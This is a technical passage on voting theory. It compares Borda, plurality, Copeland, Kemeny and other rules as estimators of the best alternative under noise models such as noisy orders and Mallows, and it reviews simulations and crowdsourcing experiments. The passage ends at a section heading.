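Horse races provide evidence about the shape of errors, if we treat a finishing order as a ranking by true speed plus random error. Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992), in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, estimated each horse's chance of winning from the bets and then compared how well different distributions of running times predicted the first three finishers. Exponential times are equivalent to the Plackett-Luce model. Gamma distributions with a higher shape parameter are less skewed, and they approach the normal case as the parameter grows. These are the log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

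| Races | Exponential | Best gamma tried | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | −2523.4 | −2503.4 (shape 30) | −2502.7 |
| Meadowlands (US) | −2845.9 | −2795.8 (shape 40) | −2792.9 |
| Japan | −8977.6 | −8950.4 (shape 4) | −8986.9 |

Normal errors fit best in Hong Kong and at Meadowlands. In Japan, a moderately skewed gamma distribution fits best, and it would make second place worth 0.58 with three nearly equal competitors. In all three data sets, Plackett-Luce is rejected in favor of a model whose scores are closer to Borda's.

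Lo and Bacon-Shone also used a simpler model, in which a horse's chance of coming second, once we know the winner, is proportional to its chance of winning raised to some power. The Plackett-Luce model implies a power of 1, but a power of about 0.76 fitted the Hong Kong and Meadowlands races. For m nearly equal competitors, Borda scores would imply a power of (m − 1)/m, or 0.9 for the typical field of ten, while normal errors imply about 0.77. Normal scores therefore fit the races better than equally spaced scores, although Borda is 99 percent efficient for a field of ten with normal errors. We can make a similar estimate for judges even when nobody knows the right answer, as long as there are enough ballots on the same designs.

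A horse race measures variation in the runners' performance rather than errors of judgment. The comparison also includes no model in which a favorite that fails to win is equally likely to finish in any other place. It shows that finishing orders look more like normal errors than like successive choice, but it can't show whether some judges guess at random or mix up the labels.

Evidence could also show that the alternatives are not alike, in which case there may be no optimal list of scores for positions. When Dansie fitted a model with normal errors to 800 people's rankings of three cars, the fit improved significantly when the model included a correlation of about 0.2 between evaluations of two of the cars. *Leading the field* (2014) discusses another case, the "small-school bias" in comparisons of schools by their students' results. Averages from small schools vary more, so a small school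 is more likely to come out on top than an equally good large one. Similarly, if judges' impressions of some designs vary more than their impressions of others, a first place for one of those designs is weaker evidence than a first place for a design they can assess reliably.

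## Noise models with an exactly optimal rule at every noise level

Suppose that exactly one of the designs folds into a stable structure and the others all fail, with no true order among the failures. A judge who compares the good design with a failure is right with probability p, and a judge who compares two failures picks either one with probability 1/2. As under noisy orders, a judge whose comparisons form a cycle starts again. In this model, Borda elects the design most likely to be best for every p above 1/2, not only when the noise is high.

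### One good design and no order among the rest

Take a vote that puts the good design in place k of m. That design wins m − k of its comparisons and loses k − 1. Each of the (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 comparisons among the failures has probability 1/2 whichever way it goes. A single attempt therefore produces this vote with probability

p^(m−k) · (1 − p)^(k−1) · (1/2)^((m−1)(m−2)/2).

Dividing by the factors that don't depend on k leaves γ^(k−1), where γ = (1 − p)/p as before. Each place that the good design drops makes the vote γ times as likely, and the order of the failures makes no difference. With independent voters the exponents add up. If a is the good design, they add up to the number of times that voters ranked something above a, which is n(m − 1) − B(a). So

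Pr(a is best | ballots) ∝ (1/γ)^B(a).

This formula is exact. Each Borda point multiplies an alternative's odds by p/(1 − p), so the alternative with the highest score is the most likely to be best at every noise level, and alternatives with the same score are equally likely to be best. We don't need to know p to choose the winner, only to say how confident we are in it.

For the nineteen judges, b leads a by one Borda point. At p = 0.7, b is best with probability 69 percent and a with 30 percent. Under noisy orders with the same p and ballots, a is more likely to be best, with probability 62 percent compared with 37 percent for b.

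The exponent can also be read as a count of swaps. A voter who ranks a in place k would have to swap it with its upper neighbor k − 1 times to put it first. Grossi describes the Borda winner as the alternative that needs the fewest such swaps to become everybody's first choice. For the nineteen judges, b needs 17 swaps, a 18 and c 22. In the model with one good design, each swap stands for one comparison that a judge got wrong.

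The first published model of this kind, from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), doesn't use comparisons. They studied which common voting rules are optimal under some noise model. For Borda, they made the probability of a vote proportional to 2^(m−k), where k is the place in which the vote ranks the best alternative. Each lower place halves the probability, so γ = 1/2 and p = 2/3. Replacing 2 with any other base above 1 also gives Borda, with a different p.

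### Scores from position probabilities

Conitzer and Sandholm's construction works for any positional scoring rule. If place k earns s(k) points, a vote that ranks the best alternative in place k has probability proportional to 2^s(k). Multiplying these probabilities over all votes gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to that alternative's total score.

Nakamura goes in the opposite direction, from the errors to the scores. The condition is that a vote's probability depends only on where it puts the best alternative. Let Pₖ be the probability that a voter puts it in place k. The optimal rule is then the positional scoring rule with the scores

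log P₁, log P₂, ..., log Pₘ.

The likelihood of a being best is an average over the true rankings that start with a. Under Nakamura's condition, each of those rankings gives the ballots the same probability, so the average equals that probability. This probability is, apart from constants, a product with one factor Pₖ per ballot, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of points.

In Nakamura's example, voters rank three balls by size, and the aim is to find the biggest. The diameters are 11.0, 10.1 and 10.0 cm. There is a true ranking, but voters can hardly tell the two smaller balls apart, so we can treat both orders of those balls as equally likely wherever a voter ranks the biggest. Suppose that 70 percent of voters rank the biggest ball first, 20 percent second and 10 percent last. If we rescale the logarithms of these percentages so that first place is worth 1 and last place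 0, second place is worth log 2 / log 7, or about 0.36, compared with 0.5 under Borda.

Under high noise, the position probabilities themselves could serve as approximate scores, because the logarithm is nearly linear close to 1/m. Away from that limit, the optimal scores depend on the ratios between the probabilities, not their differences. Under Nakamura's condition, Borda is optimal if each place is less likely than the one above by the same factor, as with 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the probabilities fall in equal steps, as with 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, second place should be worth 0.63 on a scale where first place is worth 1 and last place 0.

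Plurality is optimal if P₁ is larger than the rest, which are all equal, as *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) notes for voters who name a single candidate.

Nakamura's condition can fail in a model that seems to satisfy it. Suppose that a share q of the judges are experts and the others rank at random. If the experts know only which design is best and order the rest at random, plurality is optimal for every q. But if the experts know the complete true ranking, votes that put the best design first are not all equally likely, and plurality is optimal only when experts are very rare.

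Among the nineteen judges, the plurality winner is c, with seven first places. But six judges submitted the ranking abc, more than submitted any other, and experts who know the whole ranking would all submit the same one. Once q exceeds about 2 percent, a is therefore more likely than c to be the best alternative. When q is 10 percent, the probability of being the best is 50 percent for a and 27 percent for c.

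### What the rest of the ballot says under noisy orders

Under noisy orders, a judge also puts the best alternative in place k with probability proportional to γ^(k−1), as in the model with one good design. Condorcet's sixty ballots show that Borda is still not optimal at every p, so the optimal rule can't be inferred from these position probabilities alone.

Nakamura's condition fails here because the order of the other alternatives isn't random. If the true ranking is abc, a judge who puts a first is more likely to submit abc than acb. We can separate the two kinds of information by splitting the disagreements between the ballots and a true ranking that starts with a. Some involve a, and they number n(m − 1) − B(a) whatever the order of the rest. The others are among the remaining alternatives. Therefore

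Pr(a is best | ballots) ∝ (1/γ)^B(a) · F(a),

where F(a) is the sum of γ^(disagreements among the others), taken over all possible orders of the others. The first factor is the one from the model with one good design. The second is large if the ballots fit some order of the remaining alternatives well, and Borda ignores it.

For Condorcet's sixty voters at p = 0.6, b leads c by four Borda points, so the first factor favors b by (3/2)⁴, or about 5.1 to 1. The second factor depends on the vote between the two remaining alternatives. If c is best, these are a and b, and the voters prefer b to a by 37 to 23, as we would expect if b is truly better than a. If b is best, they are a and c, and the vote is 31 to 29. Sixty fairly accurate voters would rarely split so evenly on any pair. The second factor therefore favors c by 7.9 to 1, which outweighs the first.

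Near p = 1/2, an even split is nothing unusual, and F is almost the same for every alternative.

Whether to use the second factor depends on whether the other alternatives have a true order that the judges can perceive. If the judges can't tell them apart, we should expect an even split between a and c when b is best, so the split is not evidence against b.

### Accuracy that grows in proportion to distance

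Borda can be exactly optimal even when the truth is a complete ranking. In the family of models from the last section, the log-odds of correctly comparing two alternatives k places apart are α + β(k − 1). Truchon proved that if α = β, which makes the log-odds αk, the Borda ranking is the most likely true ranking. In this case, a judge who is right 60 percent of the time about adjacent alternatives is right 69 percent of the time about those two places apart and 77 percent of the time about those three places apart. These percentages apply before any inconsistent votes are discarded.

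Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004) worked through the case of three alternatives in detail in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*. They identified some ballots for which the Borda ranking is the most likely at all values of α and β, but Truchon later wrote that they did not notice that α = β makes it the most likely for all ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm, citing an early version of that paper, remarked that none of the rules from such models was commonly used. Truchon's note followed a year later.

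The proof is short if we write the probabilities in the right form. Let r(x) be the place of x in the true ranking, so that the best alternative has r = 1. Log-odds of αk mean that a judge prefers x to y with probability

e^(−αr(x)) / (e^(−αr(x)) + e^(−αr(y))).

Now multiply these probabilities over all comparisons on all ballots. In the numerator, each alternative x contributes one factor e^(−αr(x)) for every comparison it wins, and it wins B(x) of them. In the denominator, every pair appears once per voter, so the product is the same for every true ranking. If judges with cyclic comparisons start again, that adds a normalizing constant, which is also the same for every true ranking. What remains is

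Pr(true ranking | ballots) ∝ exp(−α · Σ r(x) · B(x)).

This is largest when alternatives with higher Borda scores have lower values of r, which gives the Borda ranking. Truchon reaches the same conclusion by swapping adjacent alternatives. If s is directly above t in the true ranking, swapping them changes the log-likelihood by α times the difference between their Borda scores, so in a most likely ranking no alternative is directly below one with a lower score.

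In this model, the top of the most likely ranking is also the alternative most likely to be best, by an extension of Truchon's argument. Condorcet's example showed that this need not hold in general. Suppose that a has a higher Borda score than b. In any true ranking with b first and a in place j, swapping the two lowers the sum Σ r(x) · B(x) by (j − 1)(B(a) − B(b)), so the new ranking is more likely than the old one. The swap pairs each ranking that starts with b with a different ranking that starts with a. Summing over these pairs shows that a is more likely than b to be best, for every α above 0. For three alternatives with a single Kemeny ranking, we can also derive this by combining Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's results.

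The exchange argument works for any pair of places, not only the first and the j-th, so the Borda winner also has the highest expected value whenever a design is worth less the lower it stands in the true ranking. The same design is therefore the best choice for a laboratory that wants the best design and for one that mainly wants to avoid the worst. Under noisy orders with p = 0.6, the best choices for these two laboratories differed on Condorcet's ballots.

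The places don't have to be equally spaced either. If each place in the true ranking has a quality θ, and a judge prefers x to y with log-odds θ(x) − θ(y), the judge's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The posterior probability is then proportional to exp(Σ θ(x) · B(x)). By the exchange argument, the Borda winner is still the alternative most likely to be best, as long as first place has the highest quality. The model with one good design is the case where one value of θ is high and the others are equal, and Truchon's model is the case where the values are equally spaced. Noisy orders don't belong to this family if there are more than two alternatives, because their log-odds are the same between first and third place as between first and second.

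The table below compares the models on Condorcet's sixty ballots. In noisy orders and Truchon's model, p is the accuracy for neighbors. In the model with one good design, p is the accuracy for comparisons with that design.

| Model | p = 0.526 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good design | b 53%, c 35% | b 83%, c 16% | b 97%, c 3% |
| Log-odds proportional to distance | b 59%, c 35% | b 84%, c 16% | b 97%, c 3% |
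| Noisy orders | b 48%, c 40% | b 39%, c 61% | b 18%, c 82% |

### Squared rank differences

Truchon's model is an old one in another form. On a single ballot that puts x in place v(x), the Borda score of x is m − v(x). Substituting this into the formula shows that the log-probability of the vote is α · Σ r(x) · v(x), apart from a constant. Both r and v run through the numbers 1 to m, so the sum of their squared differences is a constant minus 2 · Σ r(x) · v(x). If judges start again after a cycle, it follows that

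Pr(vote | true ranking) ∝ exp(−(α/2) · Σ (r(x) − v(x))²).

For example, if the true ranking is abc, the vote bca misorders a and b, which are one place apart in the true ranking, and a and c, which are two places apart. These distances add up to 3, and the squared rank differences add up to 6, twice as much.

Mallows proposed this distribution in 1957 as the "rho-model", according to *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019). Statisticians now usually call it the Mallows model with Spearman distance. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) points out that with this model's squared differences, the most likely ranking is exactly the Borda ranking, which orders the alternatives by average rank. The paper adds that statisticians had until then mostly recommended Borda for noisy orders as an approximation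 to the Kemeny ranking or a starting point in the search for it.

### How much the proportionality matters

Real accuracy is unlikely to grow exactly in proportion to distance, but for particular ballots the Borda winner is often still the best choice when it doesn't. With three alternatives, the model's shape depends only on the ratio β/α, which is 0 if all pairs are equally hard before the restarts and 1 in Truchon's model. For Condorcet's sixty ballots, Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon's formula puts b, the Borda winner, at the top of the most likely ranking whenever the ratio exceeds 1/3. Above that threshold, b is also the most likely to be best, and both results hold at any noise level.

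With a ratio of 1/3, judges who are right 60 percent of the time about neighbors are right only 63 percent of the time about designs two places apart. The case for electing the Condorcet winner c from these ballots therefore depends on distant pairs being hardly easier to compare than neighbors, apart from the effect of the restarts.

Borda can also go wrong if the judges' accuracy increases too much with the distance between designs in the true ranking. Suppose six of nine judges submit abc, one bac and two bca. Then a has 13 Borda points, b has 12 and c has 2. If the judges are right 60 percent of the time about neighbors and 84 percent of the time about designs two places apart (a ratio of 3), b has a 77 percent chance of being the best. All nine judges rank b above c, while only seven rank a above c. Because the judges are so much more accurate about designs two places apart, the unanimous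 vote is strong evidence that b and c are at opposite ends of the true ranking.

### The only neutral rule built from independent comparisons

Every positional scoring rule is optimal under some noise model. In 2011 Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer proved that Borda is the only neutral rule that can be optimal under a model in which the ground truth consists only of a winner and, given this winner, a voter's comparisons of different pairs are independent. The result assumes that the best alternative is more likely to win a comparison than to lose it.

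Most of the proof determines what the probabilities can be. Suppose that w is the best alternative, and that x and y are two others. If the model treats alternatives alike, exchanging the names of x and y changes nothing, so a voter must be equally likely to prefer either. The same exchange turns the comparison of w with x into the comparison of w with y, so w must win both with the same probability p. These two facts describe the model with one good design, for which Borda is optimal.

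We still have to rule out a model that treats the alternatives differently but produces a neutral rule. We can average such a model's log-probabilities over all renamings of the alternatives. Because the rule is neutral, each renamed version gives the same winners from the same ballots, and so does the average. The averaged scores treat the alternatives alike and still come from separate pairs, so the argument above applies to them.

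The theorem doesn't apply to plurality because plurality's noise model can't come from independent comparisons. In that model, the best alternative is equally likely to be in any place below first, so a voter who ranks one alternative above it must be more likely to rank others above it too.

Noisy orders treat the alternatives alike, but their comparisons are independent, apart from the restarts, only given the complete true ranking. If we know only that a is best, one voter's preference for b over c makes it more likely that b is truly better than c, and so that the next voter will also prefer b. The theorem therefore does not show that Borda is the right way to pick a winner whenever voters compare pairs. It also allows voters to leave some pairs uncompared, which matters for incomplete rankings.

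### Merging two groups of voters

Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that some common rules are not optimal under any noise model in which the votes are independent and follow the same distribution given the best alternative. Suppose two groups of judges vote separately, and a is the most likely best alternative given either group's ballots. The likelihood of all the ballots together is the product of the two groups' likelihoods, so a maximizes that too. An optimal rule that elects a from each group must therefore include a among the winners when the groups merge.

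Single transferable vote fails this test. It repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, one group consists of three voters who rank the alternatives cab, four who rank them abc and six who rank them bac. The rule eliminates c, and a beats b by seven to six. A second group has the same ballots with b and c exchanged, so a wins again. When the two groups are combined, a has eight first places and the other two have nine each, so the rule eliminates a first.

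Copeland and maximin fail too. Here is an example with four designs, in which seven judges vote in the first group and fourteen in the second:

| Group | Ballots |
|---|---|
| First | 4 abcd, 3 bacd |
| Second | 6 adcb, 3 cbad, 3 bacd, 1 cdba, 1 badc |

These ballots produce the following majority contests:

| Contest | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4–3 | 6–8 | 10–11 |
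| a against c | 7–0 | 10–4 | 17–4 |
| a against d | 7–0 | 13–1 | 20–1 |
| b against c | 7–0 | 4–10 | 11–10 |
| b against d | 7–0 | 7–7 | 14–7 |
| c against d | 7–0 | 7–7 | 14–7 |

In the first group, a beats everyone, so Copeland and maximin both elect it. In the second group, a wins two contests while b and c win one each, so Copeland elects a. Maximin also elects a, because a's smallest pairwise count is 6, against 4 for b and c. When the groups are combined, b beats every other design, twice by a single vote, so both rules elect b. Kemeny's rule and simplified Dodgson also elect a in each group and b in the combined group. Borda elects a all three times. No positional scoring rule can elect a in each group and then b in the combined group, because the scores from the two groups add up.

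Copeland and maximin are not optimal under any model with independent, identically distributed votes, even when they choose a full ranking instead of a winner. In Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, the two groups of ballots produce the same complete ranking, but the merged ballots produce a different one. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) shows that a neutral rule for choosing a ranking is optimal under some model of this kind exactly when it can be written so that each ballot gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. Kemeny's rule qualifies because it chooses the ranking with the most points when a ballot gives each ranking one point for every pair of alternatives that both put in the same order.

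Kemeny's rule can therefore be optimal for finding the ranking and still fail the merging test for the winner. In the example with 21 judges, the first group's Kemeny ranking is abcd, while every Kemeny ranking of the second group has c above b. The groups agree on the top alternative but not on the ranking, so the merged ranking need not start with a.

### Failing the merging test does not make a rule inaccurate

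The merging argument requires votes that are independent once we know the winner. Noisy orders don't satisfy this, and with them even the optimal choice can change when two groups that agree on it merge. For example, at p = 0.7, a is the best design with probability 70 percent given the first group's ballots and 96 percent given the second's, but given all 21 ballots, b is the best with probability 62 percent.

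This happens because each group's ballots fit well with a ranking that puts a first, but the two rankings order b and c differently. If a is the best, the first group's ballots imply that b is better than c, since all seven judges agree on this, while the second group's imply the reverse, by ten to four.

We can measure the effect of this by adding up the margins of the majorities that a true ranking contradicts in each group. If we choose a ranking for each group separately, the best rankings with a on top contradict a total of 0 in the first group and 2 in the second, while the best with b on top contradict 1 and 6. But both groups share one true ranking. If a is on top, that ranking must also contradict either the first group's margin of seven for b over c or the second group's margin of six for c over b, so its total is at least 8. The ranking bacd has a total of only 7.

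At p = 0.7, Copeland and maximin elect the design most likely to be best all three times, while Borda wrongly elects a on the merged ballots, with 47 points to b's 36. When p is below about 0.62, a is the right choice for all 21 ballots, so Copeland and maximin are wrong. Because these two rules fail the merging test, no single model of votes drawn independently given the winner makes either of them optimal for every set of ballots. The test doesn't measure how often they find the best alternative, or whether the rules that pass find it more often.

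Passing is not a strong reason to use a rule, either. The veto rule, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, passes because it is optimal if voters put the best alternative last half as often as in any other given place. And if we drop the requirement of independence, Conitzer and Sandholm show that every rule is optimal under some model. One such model gives positive probability to the sets of ballots from which the rule elects the true best alternative and zero to all others, so it assumes that the rule is never wrong. Whether a rule deserves to be used depends on whether voters' errors resemble those that make it optimal.

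## How often each rule finds the best alternative in simulations and experiments

When ten judges rank ten designs under noisy orders with p = 0.55, a single judge puts the best design first 21 percent of the time, while the Borda winner is the best design about 43 percent of the time. Simulations can measure how much worse the other rules do, which proofs that Borda is optimal or close to it don't. The size of the gap depends on where the votes come from and on whether a study scores the winner or the whole ranking.

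### Votes from the noisy orders model

Procaccia and colleagues simulated 10,000 elections with noisy rankings as votes for each point on their graphs. They compared Borda with plurality, k-approval, maximin, Copeland and Kemeny, and counted how often the selected alternatives included the true best one. Their k-approval rule gives one point to each of the top k alternatives on a ballot, where k is the number of alternatives to be selected, so it is the same as plurality when k is 1.

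The paper plots its results as curves and doesn't list success rates, so the Borda rates in the following table come from a normal approximation to the Borda scores. They could be off by a few points.

| Alternatives | Voters | p | Random choice | One judge's first choice | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 10% | 21% | about 43% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 10% | 34% | about 63% |
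| 20 | 100 | 0.505 | 5% | 6% | about 19% |

The best possible success rate was estimated with a random walk that visits each possible true ranking in proportion to its probability given the ballots. The share of time the walk spends on rankings with alternative a on top estimates the probability that a is best. At p = 0.55, Borda was almost indistinguishable from this optimum and beat every other rule by a large margin. The results were similar with 20 alternatives, 100 voters and p = 0.505. At p = 0.6, Borda still led, but by less.

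The high-noise theorem doesn't cover p = 0.55 with ten voters, so it can't explain why Borda does so well there. An alternative's Borda score leaves out how well the ballots fit some order of the other alternatives. With ten alternatives, that fit depends on the 36 contests among the other nine. For any two alternatives a and b, 28 of these contests are the same, so most of what Borda leaves out affects a and b alike. With three alternatives, a and b have none of these contests in common, which is why small examples like Condorcet's sixty voters make Borda look worse than it usually is.

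When p rises from 0.55 to 0.6, each disagreement lowers a ranking's weight by a third instead of 18 percent, so differences in this fit matter more. Another reason for the smaller lead, according to Procaccia and colleagues, is that most of the rules are already very accurate at p = 0.6. This explanation fits best when the rule selects several alternatives. When it selects only one, Borda still misses the best alternative more than a third of the time, so the rules could still differ substantially in accuracy.

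Plurality does poorly, as expected from its efficiency of only 27 percent with ten alternatives under high noise. The same calculation gives 64 percent for 3-approval and 76 percent for 5-approval. A laboratory that can't ask for full rankings would do much better to ask each judge for the top half of the designs than for a single favorite.

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, ran a similar simulation with four alternatives, ten voters and 100,000 elections at each noise level. They measured separately how well each rule found the winner and the whole ranking. Borda was the best of the simple rules up to about p = 0.6, and Kemeny did slightly better above that. Plurality was consistently the worst at finding the winner. Maximin also did badly on the whole ranking.

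Borda also did best among the simple rules when errors were normal and the true qualities were evenly spaced. At recovering the whole ranking, it did almost exactly as well as a regression method built for normal errors. This agrees with the high efficiency of Borda scores under that model.

The effect of adding alternatives depends on what we hold fixed. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) simulated 100 noisy-orders rankings at a time and found that, for a fixed γ, the true best alternative's chance of being the plurality, Borda or Condorcet winner stays roughly constant as alternatives are added. The new alternatives mostly join the bottom of the true ranking, so judges rarely rank them above the best one. If we instead raise γ so that judges keep misordering the same share of all pairs, the chance falls.

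### Accuracy that depends on distance

Truchon and Gordon (2007), in *Statistical Comparison of Aggregation Rules for Votes*, drew votes from the model in which α sets the accuracy for neighbors and β sets how fast accuracy grows with distance. The model reduces to noisy orders when β = 0 and suits Borda best when β = α. By varying α and β, they could test Borda both in the case that suits it best and in others.

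They scored each rule on its whole ranking, not just its winner. Their basic measure counts the pairs that a rule orders wrongly, with a tie counting as half a mistake. Other versions give more weight to mistakes near the top or count any imperfect ranking as wrong. They had figure skating in mind, so besides Borda and Kemeny they included two rules that skating officials had used. The 1994 rule ranks skaters mainly by their median rank. The 1998 rule is a version of Copeland's that breaks ties by Borda score.

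With nine judges and six alternatives, the rules came out in this order on the basic measure:

| Accuracy for pairs one, two and three places apart | Rules from fewest to most mistakes |
|---|---|
| 60%, 80%, 92% | Borda, 1994 rule, 1998 rule, Kemeny |
| 75%, 88%, 95% | Borda, 1994 rule, 1998 rule, Kemeny |
| 73%, 79%, 83% | 1998 rule, Kemeny, 1994 rule, Borda |
| 75% at every distance | 1998 rule, Kemeny, 1994 rule, Borda |
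| 90% at every distance | 1998 rule and Kemeny (tied), 1994 rule, Borda |
| 60% at every distance | no stable order |

Borda ranks first in the second row and last in the third, although judges are almost equally good at comparing neighbors in both. The rows differ in how quickly accuracy improves with distance, with β/α about 0.8 in the second row and 0.3 in the third.

The last row agrees with Mao and colleagues' simulation, where the order of Borda and Kemeny by accuracy switched at about p = 0.6 with a similar number of voters. At 90 percent Borda was by far the worst, but the other rules recovered the entire ranking more than 99 percent of the time, so Borda's disadvantage was small in absolute terms.

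When there were only three judges and accuracy was 75, 88 or 95 percent, Borda made the most mistakes with three to five alternatives and the fewest with eight or more.

These results are weaker evidence about picking a winner than they look. A rule can lose on this measure by confusing fifth place with sixth, which doesn't matter to the laboratory. When Truchon and Gordon gave mistakes at the top more weight, the other rules mostly kept their order, while Borda often improved, which they attribute to its many ties. But their measure that counts any imperfect ranking as wrong penalizes Borda heavily, because a single tie makes a ranking imperfect. Neither measure shows how often each rule would find the best alternative if ties for first place were broken at random.

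The simulations also included the rule that picks the most likely ranking for given values of α and β. With the true values, it beat all the other rules in almost every setting. The effect of guessing the values wrong varied a lot. When the true values were α = 0.4 and β = 1, guessing β = 3 hardly mattered, but when they were α = 1 and β = 0.3, guessing β = 0.5 made the rule worse than Kemeny. Because the rule has to examine every possible ranking, it was used with at most seven alternatives.

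### Voters who choose one place at a time

In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated the exact probability that the correct option wins when votes come from the Plackett-Luce model. That model doesn't quite favor Borda, but Borda's efficiency is still 96 percent with three options and high noise.

One study compared plurality, Borda and the Condorcet winner with two elimination rules: Hare, which is single transferable vote, and Coombs, which eliminates the option with the most last places. It found all five almost equally good when the electorate is reasonably large, with Hare and Coombs perhaps marginally ahead.

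The lead of the two elimination rules comes mostly from how List and Goodin treat ties. They count an election without a unique winner as a failure, and the elimination rules almost always produce one. A committee that has to decide would choose somehow. The table shows their results for three options with first-place probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and what happens if we pick one of the three at random whenever a rule names no unique winner:

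| Rule | 11 voters, as published | 11 voters, random choice added | 51 voters, as published | 51 voters, random choice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.419 | 0.494 | 0.666 | 0.689 |
| Condorcet winner | 0.514 | 0.537 | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Borda | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| Hare | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.737 | 0.741 |
| Coombs | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.755 | 0.757 |

With this change, Borda comes first in both electorates, though with 11 voters its lead over Coombs is negligible. Choosing only among the tied options would help it a little more. (List and Goodin's summary table gives Coombs 0.775 with 51 voters, but this must be a misprint for the 0.755 in their full results, because the three options' chances of winning would otherwise add up to more than 1.)

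The differences between the rules can look larger when we compare failure rates instead of success rates. When each voter ranks the correct option first with probability 0.51 and the others first with probabilities 0.25 and 0.24, plurality succeeds with probability 0.972 among 51 voters and Borda with 0.994, so plurality fails more than four times as often. In the closer contest from the table, plurality with 51 voters does about as well as Borda with 31, roughly as expected from their efficiencies of 57 and 96 percent.

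### People ranking puzzles and dots

In every simulation so far, the researchers chose how to generate the errors. Mao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people made the errors but the true ranking was known. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them ten cents per ranking.

One task used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three board on which you slide numbered tiles into order. Workers ranked four scrambled puzzles by the fewest moves needed to solve them, which a computer can work out exactly. The four puzzles were 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves from the solution in the easiest version, and 11, 14, 17 and 20 in the hardest. In the other task, workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The picture with the fewest always had 200, and each of the others had three to nine more dots than the one before, depending on the difficulty.

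Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of puzzles or pictures per level and about 20 rankings per set. That makes 3,200 rankings per task, from around 1,300 people in total. The researchers then drew random groups of ten voters from each set and applied every rule to the same groups.

Borda was consistently among the rules that made the most mistakes in finding the winner on both tasks, and at several points the difference from another rule was significant at the 1 percent level. Plurality, the worst rule in the simulations, was never the worst here. The results for the whole ranking were closer to the theory. Plurality and maximin made clearly more mistakes than Borda, Kemeny and the regression method, and none of those three was clearly best.

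This is the most direct evidence against using Borda to pick a winner, but it doesn't show that plurality is better. *Social Choice for Human Computation*, an earlier workshop paper by Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2012), compares first-place mistakes under plurality and Borda in the puzzle task. It reports p-values of 0.10, 0.93, 0.58 and 0.72 at the four levels of difficulty. Drawing many groups of ten voters produces many elections, but each level has only 40 sets of puzzles, which is too few to detect a small difference.

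Plurality's performance, which was about as good as Borda's, therefore needs explaining. Under noisy orders with four alternatives and high noise, plurality should perform as if it had lost 40 percent of its ballots.

The workshop paper had also reported that Kemeny found the winner significantly more often than any other rule. It even beat a positional scoring rule whose points the researchers had chosen in hindsight to fit the correct answers. The 2013 paper corrects an error in how they had broken Kemeny ties, and it no longer reports this advantage. Ties are common with ten voters, since two equally matched alternatives split the vote five to five about a quarter of the time. A program that checks the 24 possible rankings starting with the true one, and keeps the first of several that tie, would settle every tie in favor of the truth. Procaccia and colleagues avoided this problem in their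 simulations by breaking ties at random.

### Why the models predicted the experiment badly

One likely reason for the puzzle results is that the workers differed in skill. Most compared the boards in their heads, but some cut out paper tiles, and a few wrote programs that found the exact answer. Plurality is better suited to a mixture of experts and near-guessers than to noisy rankings.

That explanation works less well for the dots. Mao and colleagues chose this task because extra effort would hardly help, and the workers' comments gave no sign of different strategies, so they found the result for the dots more surprising. Some sets may also have been misleading for everyone. A puzzle can look nearly solved and still need many moves, and a picture with clustered dots may look emptier than it is. These errors aren't independent, and no rule that uses only the rankings can reliably correct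 them. They would make the rules' results more similar, but they wouldn't by themselves favor plurality.

*Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) fitted several models to rankings from the same two tasks. A model of true quality plus normally distributed error came closest to the observed frequencies of pairwise comparisons. If the errors have the same spread for every alternative, that model favors Borda over plurality, so its good fit seems to make the experiment more puzzling.

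But a model can match the pairwise frequencies and still be wrong about how often each alternative is ranked first. Mao and colleagues made their rankings available, so anyone could count how often workers put the best alternative in each place. If those counts don't favor plurality, plurality's good result is more likely to be due to chance or to misleading sets.

### Later experiments

There doesn't seem to be a larger replication of the first-place comparison. Later work with known true rankings has mostly asked voters for more information. In "surprisingly popular" voting, people give their own answer and predict others' answers, and the method picks the answer that is more common than predicted. This can find the correct answer when most voters are wrong, if the voters who know it expect to be in the minority.

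*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings and measures errors in both the top alternative and the whole ranking. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) applies it to recovering the full ranking from voters who rank only some of the alternatives. The method did significantly better than Borda, Copeland and maximin, but those rules used only the votes, without the predictions. The comparison therefore shows that the predictions are worth collecting, but it is little help in choosing a rule without them. *SP-Rank* (2026) is a dataset of rankings with secondary information.

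## Large electorates: which rules converge on the best alternative and how fast

Under noisy orders with a fixed p above 1/2, Borda, plurality, Copeland, maximin and Kemeny all find the best alternative if the electorate is large enough, so they differ only in how many voters they need. The best alternative gets the most first places on average, because first-place probabilities fall by a factor of γ with each step down the true ranking. It ranks above each rival with probability at least p, so with enough voters it wins every majority contest. It also has the highest expected Borda score.

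*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) finds that, under noisy rankings, the chance that the worst of three candidates is the Condorcet winner falls exponentially with the number of voters. The fall isn't smooth, because contests can tie when the number of voters is even.

### The winner takes fewer voters than the whole ranking

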